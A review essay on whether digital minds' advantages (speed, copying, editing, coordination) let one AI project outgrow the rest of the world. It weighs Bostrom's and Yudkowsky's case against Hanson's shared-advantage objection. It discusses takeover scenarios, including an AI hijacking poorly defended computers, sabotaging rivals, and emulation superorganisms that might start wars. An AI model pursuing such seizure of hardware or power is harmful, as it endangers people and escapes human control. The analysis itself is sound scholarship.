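# Do the advantages of digital minds let one AI project improve itself faster than the rest of the world?

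## What the argument claims and what the objection denies

Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement to them may speed up the next. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about how far such a loop could go. They also disagree about whether it would run across the whole economy or inside one organisation that leaves everyone else behind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom judged that, without extensive collaboration beforehand, a single AI project would probably pull ahead of the rest of the world and become able to dominate it. The book lists ten advantages that machine minds would have, among them speed, copying and direct editing. The research group AI Impacts reprints the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected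 in a review the same year that "all software shares those advantages".

Hanson disputed what follows from these advantages, not that machines could have them. An advantage is always relative to someone else, so what follows depends on whom the machines are compared with.

### Better than brains, better than rivals

Bostrom's list compares machines with people. For example, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about ten million times faster. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) makes the same comparison in its definitions. It defines a digital mind as a mind that runs on a computer, whether engineers designed it or copied it from a human brain, and an "advantage" as anything that may help digital minds achieve their goals better than humans can. These advantages over brains belong to software in general,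 regardless of who owns it.

An advantage over rivals, by contrast, is a way in which one project outdoes other projects and the rest of the world. A project here means one organisation or team developing AI, together with the systems it runs.

Suppose two insurance firms each employ two hundred clerks to settle claims, and both buy the same program, which settles a day's claims in a minute. Neither firm gains on the other, because both have cut the same cost, and competition will probably force them to pass much of the saving on to customers. The program's advantage over human brains is still real, since a third firm that kept its clerks would be in serious trouble. But to get ahead, one of the first two firms would need something the other lacks, such as a year's head start with the program or a private improvement to its code.

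In one of Sotala's own examples, a mind that thinks 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year, which would let it outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources "but without the speed advantage". If both minds ran on the same chips, neither would gain that time over the other.

An advantage of machines over brains is easy to confuse with an advantage of one machine over the rest of the world. In 2008 Hanson debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, in a series of blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Early on, Hanson tried to summarize Yudkowsky's case: a machine can rewrite its own source code, while a brain can barely modify itself; so, other things equal, a machine's intelligence grows faster than a brain's; whatever grows faster wins in the end; so a single computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence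 to taking over the world. The early steps compare a machine with a brain, but the last compares one machine with everything else, including other machines, and no step rules out a second computer growing at the same rate.

That was Hanson's wording, and Yudkowsky did not adopt it. He argued from feedback that an AI that uses much of its output to make itself more efficient will either improve very little or, above some threshold, improve very rapidly. This is a better argument that self-improvement could be fast. But it too describes what happens to an AI above the threshold, and does not settle how many AIs might cross it at about the same time.

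### Three claims

People who expect one AI project to take over usually believe three things:

1. AI progress becomes fast.
2. It becomes fast in one place only.
3. The leader gains a decisive strategic advantage.

An intelligence explosion, as the opening claim uses the term, is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, sets out his categories of speed in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). A slow transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Bostrom thought a moderate or fast transition was more likely than a slow one.

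The argument for an intelligence explosion can be made without mentioning projects, and it applies whether the machines belong to one company or a thousand. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that there will be human-level AI, then soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. Each step is conditional on nothing intervening, such as a war or a decision to stop. The later steps rest on the claim that a machine better than people at designing machines can design an even better one.

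A local intelligence explosion happens inside a single project, which then outgrows everyone else. Hanson's description, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, starts with one AI system and a small supporting team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in software architecture and applies it to its system, and the team and system together race ahead.

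AI could progress quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. Near the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson asked readers to imagine a large community of AI developers who have real customers, mostly follow common standards, and share much of what their systems contain. He wrote that the AI sector as a whole "might grow very quickly", but that it was hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky accepted that this picture is coherent. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes a world of many similar AIs in which selling an innovation to all the others pays far better than hoarding it, so most of the pressure improving any one machine comes from outside it. He thought this world less likely than one in which a single project pulls ahead, mainly because he expected very large returns when an AI reinvests in its own thinking.

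An explosion could be local without giving anyone control of the world. A participant in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) cites a definition of Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. After a local explosion that multiplied its productivity by a thousand, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and after a ten-thousandfold increase it would have a modest share of world output. Christiano also thought a firm that rich was more likely to lose its assets to force than to seize other people's without serious repercussions. Another participant found this standard too demanding, since a project might need only a well-chosen part of the world,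 such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and not half of its economy. Under either standard, whether a project that outgrows everyone else comes to dominate them also depends on where it started and what the others do about it.

Similar terms add to the confusion. A post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies discusses Sotala's paper under the heading of a "Decisive Advantage Thesis", meaning that AIs could have decisive advantages over humans. Bostrom uses a nearly identical phrase for one actor's lead over everyone else.

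The three claims are logically separate but correlated. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately absurd example in which a simple trick yields superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, so no runner-up finds it in time. Christiano, who was much more doubtful than Yudkowsky about such abrupt change, agreed that very fast change would tend to produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Evidence about speed is therefore also some evidence about dominance, and its strength depends on the size of the gaps between projects and how quickly discoveries spread between them.

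### What travels and what stays inside

In economics, a spillover is the gain that others get from one party's discoveries, whether they buy, imitate, read about or steal them. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* introduces the idea with the question of why the country that knows most doesn't draw further and further ahead, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. The reason is that knowledge crosses borders. When the paper was written, China's economy was growing faster than Australia's (about 8% a year compared with 3%) because China could easily import what others had already worked out.

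Yudkowsky's contrasting case is the human lineage and the chimpanzees. Improvements to hominid brains did not enter the chimpanzee gene pool, so chimpanzees fell further behind instead of catching up. Together, the two cases show that self-feeding growth can end in convergence or in a runaway lead, and that leakage can decide which, though neither case measures anything about AI.

Crossover is Bostrom's term for the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from other people's work on it. Grace illustrates the idea in *Superintelligence 6* with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its own staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast as the last, which is far too small a gain to be called an explosion. If Google's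 services also organised its employees' thoughts, fed them and drove them around, a 10% improvement in all of those services might make the employees close to 10% more productive, and the feedback would start to matter.

Crossover matters to the contest between projects because it changes where their progress comes from. Sotala reports Yudkowsky's calculation that a project creating only 1% of the progress it uses speeds up by half a percent if it becomes 50% better at creating progress. The other 99% comes from outside, and rivals can use much of it too. Grace concluded in *Superintelligence 7* that if most of a system's improvement before crossover comes from the rest of the world, then the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast.

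By Bostrom's definition, an AI system reaches crossover when it drives most of its own improvement. A laboratory's AI could do this by taking over the work of the laboratory's researchers, but the project as a whole would not be self-sufficient if the laboratory still bought chips from suppliers and read its competitors' papers. If several laboratories reached crossover in the same year, it would be another advantage of digital minds over brains rather than an advantage for one laboratory over the rest.

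### What the objection leaves alone

Hanson replies that advantages shared by all software give no single project an edge (the shared-advantage objection). If he is right, the list of digital advantages doesn't support a local explosion, in which one project improves itself faster than the rest of the world, but it doesn't follow that people will keep up with machines.

In 2008, Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than to argue that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. Five years later he added the reason that a newly discovered way of thinking can pass from one machine to another but does not easily pass into human brains, which have "no USB ports". Discoveries could flow freely among all the AI projects on Earth and still leave biological humans roughly in the position of chimpanzees.

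Hanson answered this with a separate argument. He said AIs would depend on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would find it hard to get rid of humans while preserving those institutions. Whether he is right depends on questions of law and power, and someone could reject his argument while fully accepting the shared-advantage objection.

### From 1965 to the present

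The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's comparison, like most later ones, was with "any man however clever" and not with other machines. The 2008 debate also compared an AI project with its rivals, and towards the end Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". Sotala's 2012 survey catalogued the advantages of digital minds over humans. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described both the local and global scenarios and conceded that Hanson's arguments had made him take the global one more seriously. Bostrom's book and Hanson's review followed.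 Grace also had doubts. In the reading group that autumn, she thought it a long way from saying that effort on an AI project will increase to saying that the project will rival the whole world in producing what it needs to improve. She considered the case for the second claim insufficient but did not say the claim was false.

All of them were arguing about machines that did not yet exist. In 2014 Hanson thought that software might come to rival human abilities "in centuries". By December 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so that timetable now looks too slow. But the error is little evidence about whether one project can outpace the others, because Hanson was forecasting when machines would match human abilities. Several leading developers now have similar capabilities, and each can copy, edit and run its software at machine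 speed.

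## The case that digital advantages let one system pull ahead

Bostrom lists ten advantages of machine minds, five in hardware and five in software. Sotala groups a similar set into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and "human handicaps", meaning faults in human reasoning that a machine need not share. Most of the advantages on both lists involve speed, copying, editing or coordination. Those who expect one system to pull ahead think these traits reinforce each other, because a fast mind that can rewrite itself may get better at rewriting, and its copies can divide up the work.

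### Speed and size

Processors are far faster than neurons, but the brain makes up part of the difference by doing many things at once. It is bad at long chains of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. According to the list that AI Impacts reprints, anything a brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred such steps. Computers can run much longer chains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky imagines people talking without a break for 150,000 years, one remark every five seconds, which comes to about a trillion remarks in sequence. A 2013 processor performs a hundred times as many steps in a day, though each step is far simpler than a remark.

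Signals also travel faster in machines, which allows a single mind to be larger. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, while processors can communicate optically at 300 million metres a second. Bostrom calculates how large a system can be if a signal must travel between any two parts and back within ten milliseconds. A brain would have to stay under 0.11 cubic metres, a ball about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could fill 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, roughly the volume of a dwarf planet. In practice, skulls and food supplies keep brains well below their limit, whereas a computer can be moved to a larger building. Greater size does not guarantee greater intelligence, though, since sperm whales have brains about five times as large as ours.

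People can hold four or five items in mind at a time, and by one estimate an adult brain stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Bostrom warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's, but he expects machines to hold more in working memory at once, which would let them grasp relationships that people have to work through piece by piece. Machines also don't tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades.

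Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in a review of Bostrom's book that running faster only saves time, since a slower system would eventually reach the same results. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, accepts this but argues that the time saved is the worry. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people, which Bostrom considers physically possible, would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

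Research depends on equipment as well as thinking. The reply to Davis concedes that if a discovery needs a new particle accelerator, the time it takes to build one may matter more than how fast anyone thinks. Yudkowsky makes the same concession about astronomy, where researchers who thought twice as fast might gain little because they would still be waiting for telescope time. But he points out that most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the bottleneck, they would run it around the clock, as astronomers do, so in most fields progress is probably limited by the researchers. This is a good argument about today's laboratories, but it tells us less about laboratories full of fast-thinking machines, which would soon use up the equipment's idle time. Yudkowsky accepts that building better instruments could then slow an AI down.

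Adding processors helps less than making each one faster. Sotala gives the formula, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, then n processors finish the job faster than one processor by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If nine hours of a ten-hour job can be split across processors and one hour has to run in order, then f, the share that can be split, is 0.9. Ten processors do the job 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred do it 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times. No number of processors can speed it up more than tenfold, because one hour of the work still can't be split. A project with a thousand times its rival's hardware could therefore finish some jobs only slightly sooner.

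The computer scientist John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. In the original ten hours, a thousand processors could finish the sequential hour and then do a thousand times as much of the parallel work. Sotala concludes that extra parallel hardware might let a mind follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations, even when it can't reach a given answer sooner. The brain works in parallel, so at least some thinking must divide well among processors.

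### Copying

A child needs two or three decades before it can do most kinds of productive work, and raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to 2010 figures that Sotala cites. A copy of a trained digital mind starts with everything the original learned, and its main cost is the hardware it runs on.

The number of copies a project can run therefore depends on how much computing power each one needs, which nobody knew in 2012. Sotala reports a likely range of 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second for emulating a human brain in real time, and guesses as low as 10^11 for an AI that engineers design from scratch. In his example, a mind needs 10^13 operations a second and hijacks as many home computers as the best malware of 2012 could, with each computer a hundred times more powerful than in 2012. The mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself,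 but the same computers could not run even one brain emulation in real time.

Bostrom thinks a project could often expand quickly by buying hardware. If the first human-level system ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would multiply its computing power by thousands. If it already needed a supercomputer, expansion would be much harder. He expects the software to arrive late enough that plenty of hardware already exists to run it, a situation he calls a hardware overhang. Similarly, he thinks a machine that reached human level could quickly absorb the internet by reading it.

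A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* doubted that such easy gains would still be available. They argued that the project would presumably have already bought any hardware that was cheap and useful, and that an AI that can read very fast would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Current practice supports this objection, since developers use vast amounts of text and hardware to train their systems long before those systems match people at everything. An overhang can still occur if some last insight makes previously useless resources usable, but then the sudden gain comes from the insight.

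Competition limits how much any one owner can profit from copying a digital mind. Sotala, following Hanson, argues that people will keep copying a profitable worker until its wage falls to the cost of running it. Bostrom accepts this for a competitive market, where investors bid up the price of computers until another copy earns only what it costs. But he notes that if only one project has the technology, no rival can bid for the hardware to put it to the same use, so the project may get its computers for less. Copying is therefore most profitable for a project that is already the only one with the technology.

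### Editing

Experimenting on software is easier than experimenting on living tissue. Bostrom suggests that one could add neurons to one region of an emulated brain's cortex and see what happens. Sotala describes a mind that makes thousands or millions of copies of itself, tries a different change in each, tests them all over a long period, and deletes those that got worse.

Better algorithms can improve performance more than faster hardware does. On one benchmark problem in production planning, performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 coming from faster hardware and roughly 43,000 from better algorithms. This shows how inefficient software can be, but because human researchers found the improvements, it is little evidence of how quickly a program could find inefficiencies in itself.

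A digital mind could also acquire abilities that brains lack. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, but people find it effortless and geometry difficult because brains have dedicated machinery for seeing. Bostrom expects that a mind with equally specialised machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy would have a big advantage over people who use general-purpose thought for those things. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. It would recognise that two very different-looking programs do the same thing, much as we see a blue object as blue under yellow or red light. A module for designing other modules would be especially valuable, because improving it would improve everything it designed afterwards.

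A digital mind could also edit its own motivation. One that never got bored would outwork a person, but a mind could edit itself into believing that it has achieved its goals when it hasn't, and it may then see no reason to undo the change. Sotala also mentions heuristics, such as people's tendency, when asked how much a company will have grown in five years, to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing lately. A digital mind might remove that habit from itself.

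This case depends on minds being easy to understand and modify. Sotala regards whether they are as one of the two main open questions in the subject, along with how fast hardware improves. Engineers might design an AI to be easy to understand and let it read its own design documents, but a copied brain would have no such documents. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind could be slow for both the mind itself and its makers.

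Sotala's simplest example of self-improvement is an AI that finds a paper describing a better version of an algorithm it uses and swaps in the new version. No brain can do that, but every other AI that uses the algorithm can as soon as it finds the paper.

### Coordination

Large groups of people cooperate badly even when they want the same thing. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that each member is tempted to let the others do the work, because one person's contribution makes almost no difference and everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. Bostrom imagines a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would not have this problem. A billion copies could also pool their memories every hour, so that each knew everything any of them had learned in the previous hour.

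James Bach argues that companies, governments and churches are already agents more powerful than any person, so AI would only add to the power organisations have. Sotala agrees in part. An organisation can do more work at once by hiring, but it can't think faster. It also becomes less efficient as it grows, and factions inside it can replace its goals with their own. Copies of a digital mind that share the same goals might escape both problems. It is less certain that their goals would stay the same. John Danaher, who wrote the IEET post on Sotala's paper, wondered whether some self-interest might be a useful trick for any very intelligent machine.

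Bostrom notes that two minds can swap memories as files only if they store them in the same format. First-generation brain emulations would not, and two arbitrary AI systems might not either. This limit makes digital minds less impressive than they first appear, but it supports the case for one project pulling ahead. Copies of one program share a format automatically, while a competitor's program may not be able to read their files. What one copy learns could then spread through its whole project within the hour without reaching competitors.

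### Bostrom's rate equation

The lists so far describe what machines can do. To get from there to how fast a machine improves, Bostrom uses a simple equation:

dI/dt = O / R

The left side is the rate at which the system's intelligence, I, increases. O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to being improved. O is the sum of the effort from the system itself, its project, and the rest of the world. The system contributes very little at first, but more as it becomes more capable. Crossover comes when it contributes more than the other two combined.

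Suppose that after crossover the system does all the work of improving itself, its effort is proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant. Then its intelligence, I, grows exponentially, with dI/dt = I/k for some constant k. Depending on k, it might double every decade or every few seconds.

In Bostrom's more dramatic example, recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Before crossover, people working at a constant rate double the system's ability every 18 months. At crossover the system's own effort equals theirs, and its effort keeps increasing after that. The first doubling after crossover takes 7.5 months, the next takes 4.7, and the one after that 2.7. Within 18 months ability has grown more than a thousandfold. The equation gives infinite ability at 18 months, so it must stop applying before then. Bostrom says these equations are only illustrations, and MIRI makes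 the same point in defending him against Davis, who had read him as treating intelligence as one precise quantity.

The example's conclusion depends on an assumption about recalcitrance that it doesn't justify. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tries the opposite assumption, that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If effort and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, they cancel out, and the system gains about the same amount every month, so there is no intelligence explosion. In an intermediate case, where recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence, intelligence grows with the square of time, which is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Benthall writes that Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance, but Bostrom does say that the transition could still be fast despite a moderate rise if effort grew quickly enough.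 However, he gives no measurement that would show which case we are in, and the estimates of research returns that might do so came later.

Benthall also uses the example of prediction to argue that a mind can't improve far by working on itself alone. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. After that it needs more hardware or better data, which it has to get from outside. These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that any actual system is near them, and a program could improve enormously before it came close. Benthall does establish that a self-improving system may still depend on chips and data that belong to other people.

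Crossover is also harder to reach than it looks from the equation. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace lays out Bostrom's argument in ten steps. The step she finds most controversial is that effort before crossover will either be enough to cause explosive growth by itself or soon bring the system to crossover. Her doubt that a project could come to rival the whole world applies to this step.

### Why the rest of the world might not catch up

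Bostrom argues that a project with a few hundred people may contribute more to its own system than millions of outside scientists who have never seen it. In the equation, outside research counts only so far as it improves that particular system, and most of it is about something else. Occasionally a project has even had more relevant talent than everyone else put together. Bostrom's example is the Manhattan Project, which gathered a very large share of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to build the atomic bomb.

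This explains who improves the leader's system, but it doesn't settle whether the leader outpaces its rivals, because they aim their research at their own systems. The world's effort can contribute almost nothing to the leader's progress and still contribute a lot to the progress of five competitors. For the leader to pull away, its system would have to be easier to improve than theirs, or its effort would have to grow faster. Reaching crossover well before them could also be enough, depending on how much advantage a given head start provides.

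Bostrom gives further reasons to think a leading AI could keep its lead. A human organisation loses secrets when employees leave or take bribes. An AI whose parts all share its goals would not lose secrets this way. A follower can also fall too far behind to benefit from what it does find out. If the leader has moved to a new kind of system, its latest improvements may be useless on the older systems its rivals still run. Bostrom compares such a follower to a racing cyclist who drops so far back that the riders ahead no longer shield him from the wind. A sufficiently strong leader might also sabotage its rivals.

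These reasons do concern rivals, although the one about loyalty compares an AI with a company run by people. An AI's loyalty would give the leader an edge over competitors that still depend on human staff to keep their secrets, but the edge would shrink as competitors handed the same work to their own AI systems. Bostrom also says that the usual human problems apply to the leading project as long as people run it.

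### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky starts from a similar idea but treats self-improvement as an investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he asks how much thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He illustrates the possible answers with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Fermi's team ran the reactor at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

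The pile's output grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products broke down. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's gains could be delayed or prompt in a similar way. Gains that depend on someone building a chip factory arrive slowly, while gains from rewriting code or renting computers can be reinvested almost at once. He warns that uranium is no evidence about minds, and uses the pile only to show how the same kind of process can die out, grow slowly or explode.

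Quick returns matter because they compound. Yudkowsky compares an investment that pays a hundredfold after a year with one that pays 0.1% every hour. Reinvested each hour, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. An AI looking for the best return would therefore tend to improve its code before turning to the factories.

He sets out three cases. In the first, most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step of progress, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one, and improvement would gradually stop. In the second, AI speeds up the world economy gradually and no single AI matters much, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. In the third, which he expects, returns are so high and quick that the first system to get them transforms itself on hardware it already has or can easily obtain.

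His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get to *Homo erectus* from earlier ancestors. If intelligence became drastically harder to improve as it rose, he argues, the fossil record should show the later step taking much longer. Selection is also very inefficient and works without foresight, so an intelligent designer ought to do better. And people have never been able to use their discoveries to speed up their neurons or enlarge their brains, while an AI could make comparable changes to itself.

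A sceptic can explain the same history differently. Perhaps our ancestors crossed one threshold, the ability to pass on knowledge, and nearly everything that separates us from chimpanzees comes from large numbers of people accumulating ideas. A machine that already has language and a store of written knowledge could not cross that threshold again. Yudkowsky grants that there may have been such thresholds, but finds it very unlikely that a species as young as ours has already passed all the big ones. That is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us how large the next gain would be. It is also hard to estimate that gain for software from the fossil record, which shows what selection did to brains.

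Yudkowsky thinks that having more minds is worth less than having bigger or faster ones, and that having better-designed ones is worth most. For example, ten chimpanzees can't replace a human researcher. If he is right, copying is the least important digital advantage and editing the most important, so the contest between projects would depend mainly on which one finds the better design.

He also describes the conditions under which the explosion would happen in one place. In his most local scenario, only a few projects lead, they publish little, and their systems are so different that an improvement to one is no use to another. One project makes a basic discovery and doesn't share it, and its system can spread over more and more hardware while still acting as a single agent. Late in the process its abilities jump, so that a rival only seven days behind is hopelessly outclassed. Several of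 these conditions concern secrecy, the number of competitors and how much their systems have in common, rather than any advantage of machines over brains.

In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that increase the best competitor's lead over the others, such as few leaks of information and a design that depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky agreed and added others, including how differently the competitors are built and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He said he gave most of his attention to these and to the way early wins help with later ones. He also noted that many people can use the same good design at once, but that an AI that seized all the poorly defended computers on the internet could then keep other AIs off them. That would make the ability to copy itself an advantage over other software, at least for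 the first AI to seize those computers.

### Copies that act as one organism

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that shared goals among copies could be worth more than smoother teamwork. He writes about emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, as worker ants do for a colony.

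Emulations' willingness to be deleted lets a superorganism get more work out of them. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. The superorganism could save an emulation at its best, run a copy of that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when the task was done. An emulation that cared about its own survival would object to this. Shulman thinks this method might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

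Shulman expects larger gains from experiments. A superorganism could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, or make different changes to their software, and then build the next generation from the ones that did best. Many changes would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on deleting the failures and reusing their hardware. He says little here about whether it would be right to treat the copies this way. Some discoveries would work only on the lineage in which they were made, and the more such discoveries there are, the further ahead a successful lineage would get.

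Deletion also keeps the group loyal. Copies that live a long time have different experiences and may come to want different things, but a group can replace its members with fresh copies before this happens. Such a group could keep control of its discoveries without patents or courts. A company that sold an improved emulation would have to worry about customers making illegal copies, whereas the group's members would not copy themselves more than the group wanted.

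Shulman's argument is about competition between software minds, unlike most of the list of digital advantages. He expects competition to push the wages of emulations down to the cost of their hardware. At that point, even a modest gain in productivity would let a superorganism outbid self-concerned emulations for the computers they need to exist. Countries would face similar pressure. If economies doubled every few weeks, as some models of an emulation economy predict, small differences in growth would compound quickly. After a year, an economy that doubled every three weeks would be about twenty times the size of one that started equal but doubled every four weeks. A superorganism might also accept a war that a society of individuals would not. If it struck first and retaliation destroyed 90% of its members, it could soon replace them with copies running on new hardware built from the spoils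 of war.

In a talk at Oxford the same January, Shulman extended the idea from emulations to intelligent programs in general, according to the abstract of *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Oxford Martin School, 2010). In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson took the paper as an auxiliary argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

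Shulman's argument about superorganisms is weaker support for one project pulling ahead than it may appear. He shows why superorganisms, whose members accept deletion, might beat minds that don't, but anyone with suitable emulations could form one, and he expects several to exist. In his account, they might merge into a single world power by agreement, without any one project having outgrown the rest. Each superorganism would supply copies to joint inspection teams, whose members could watch one another as well as everyone else. After an inspection, the teams would return to a saved state and so forget any military secrets they had seen.

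### Which steps are about rivals

Danaher's post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies examines which arguments rely on the claim that AIs could have decisive advantages over humans. The claim supports Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which requires machines to be better than people at designing machines. It also supports what Danaher calls the doomsday argument, which holds that an entity vastly more powerful than us, with goals opposed to ours, would probably mean our doom, and that any greater-than-human AI is likely to be such an entity.

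Danaher examined two arguments that rely on digital minds having decisive advantages over humanity. Danaher found the case for those advantages reasonably strong, but thought them "not quite enough in themselves" to establish either argument. Someone would still have to show that the advantages are of the right kind, such as the kind that leads to repeated self-improvement. The same test applies to the claim that one project will pull ahead, but there the comparison is with other AI projects, so an advantage is of the right kind only if those projects lack it.

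| Step in the case | What it compares | What a lead over rivals would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Processors are faster than neurons | Machine and brain | Better chips, or more of them, than rivals have |
| A trained mind can be copied | Machine and brain | More hardware, or sole possession of a mind worth copying |
| Software can edit itself | Machine and brain | Discoveries that stay inside the project |
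| Copies share goals and memories | Machines and human groups | Rivals whose systems coordinate less well |
| Improvement accelerates after crossover | A system and its earlier self | An earlier crossover, or a system that is easier to improve |
| Most of the world's research is not aimed at the leader's system | One project and the outside world's help to it | Little research aimed at rival systems |
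| Superorganisms outcompete self-concerned emulations | Two kinds of software | Rivals that can't or won't organise in the same way |

Hanson replies that all software shares these advantages. His reply is strongest against the first four rows, which compare digital minds with brains or with groups of people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky answer him better when they argue from secrecy, incompatible designs and the seizure of scarce hardware, because one project can have those advantages while its rivals do not.

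## Hanson's objection that all software shares these advantages

Hanson ends his 2014 review of *Superintelligence* by asking readers what he is missing. He had long found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people. But he couldn't see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go within weeks from losing to a single person with ordinary tools to taking over the world. ("Weeks" is Hanson's reading of Bostrom, whose fast and moderate transitions range from minutes to years.) Hanson gives only half a sentence to the point that all software shares the digital advantages, and most of his argument concerns growth rates.

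### Why shared feedback gives no lead

Hanson's reasoning has four steps:

1. To take over the world from a small start, a project must innovate faster than everyone else combined.
2. Everyone else is already trying as hard as they can to innovate.
3. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but this feedback works nearly as strongly outside the project as inside it.
4. So the feedback gives the project little gain relative to the world.

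Suppose a project starts with a ten-thousandth of the rest of the world's ability to improve software. If feedback makes both double every month, each will be 4,096 times as capable after a year, and the project will still have a ten-thousandth of the world's ability. If the project doubles every week and the world every four weeks, the project catches up in about eighteen weeks. Explaining that difference in growth rates requires a cause that speeds up the project but not the rest of the world. Machine speed, copying and editing don't qualify, because the world's software has them too. This calculation assumes steady doubling, though. If growth keeps accelerating, a head start can widen even when everyone follows the same growth law.

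Hanson also objected to Bostrom's chart of the transition, in which a project's ability rises past two flat lines, one for an individual human and one for all humanity. He took the flat lines to mean that the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools barely improve in the meantime. The lines are flat because Bostrom defines both by today's human ability. But this definition helps Hanson's case, because a system that has passed today's humanity has not necessarily passed the humanity of its own time, which will also have better software.

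A project could take over without out-innovating everyone, for example by stealing. Hanson later allowed for this in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), where he described a system that becomes better than the rest of the world at theft, innovation, or some mixture of the two. The objection still applies, because other people's AI systems would guard their property with the same digital advantages.

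In Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), Hanson defended the claim that everyone is already trying to improve things. He argued that investors look for whatever they can improve most cheaply, until an extra dollar earns about the same return everywhere. This is a good reason to doubt that investors are neglecting a known opportunity for vast improvement, but a weaker reason to rule out a discovery that nobody has made yet, since investors can't put money into an opportunity they don't know about.

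Hanson's objection depends mostly on the claim that feedback works nearly as well outside the project as inside it. This is true of tools that anyone can buy. But a project that reserves its best programming AI for its own staff gets feedback that nobody else gets, so Hanson needs a reason to think it couldn't do this for long.

### What secrecy costs

Hanson argues that a project that isolates itself prevents others from building on its discoveries, but also gives up revenue that would help it grow. Meanwhile, its rivals sell their improvements, spend the proceeds on new work and buy improvements from each other.

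In his 2008 exchange of posts with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. The company sells a few minor patents but keeps everything important in house until its costs are low enough that it can suddenly expand into and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that such a company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

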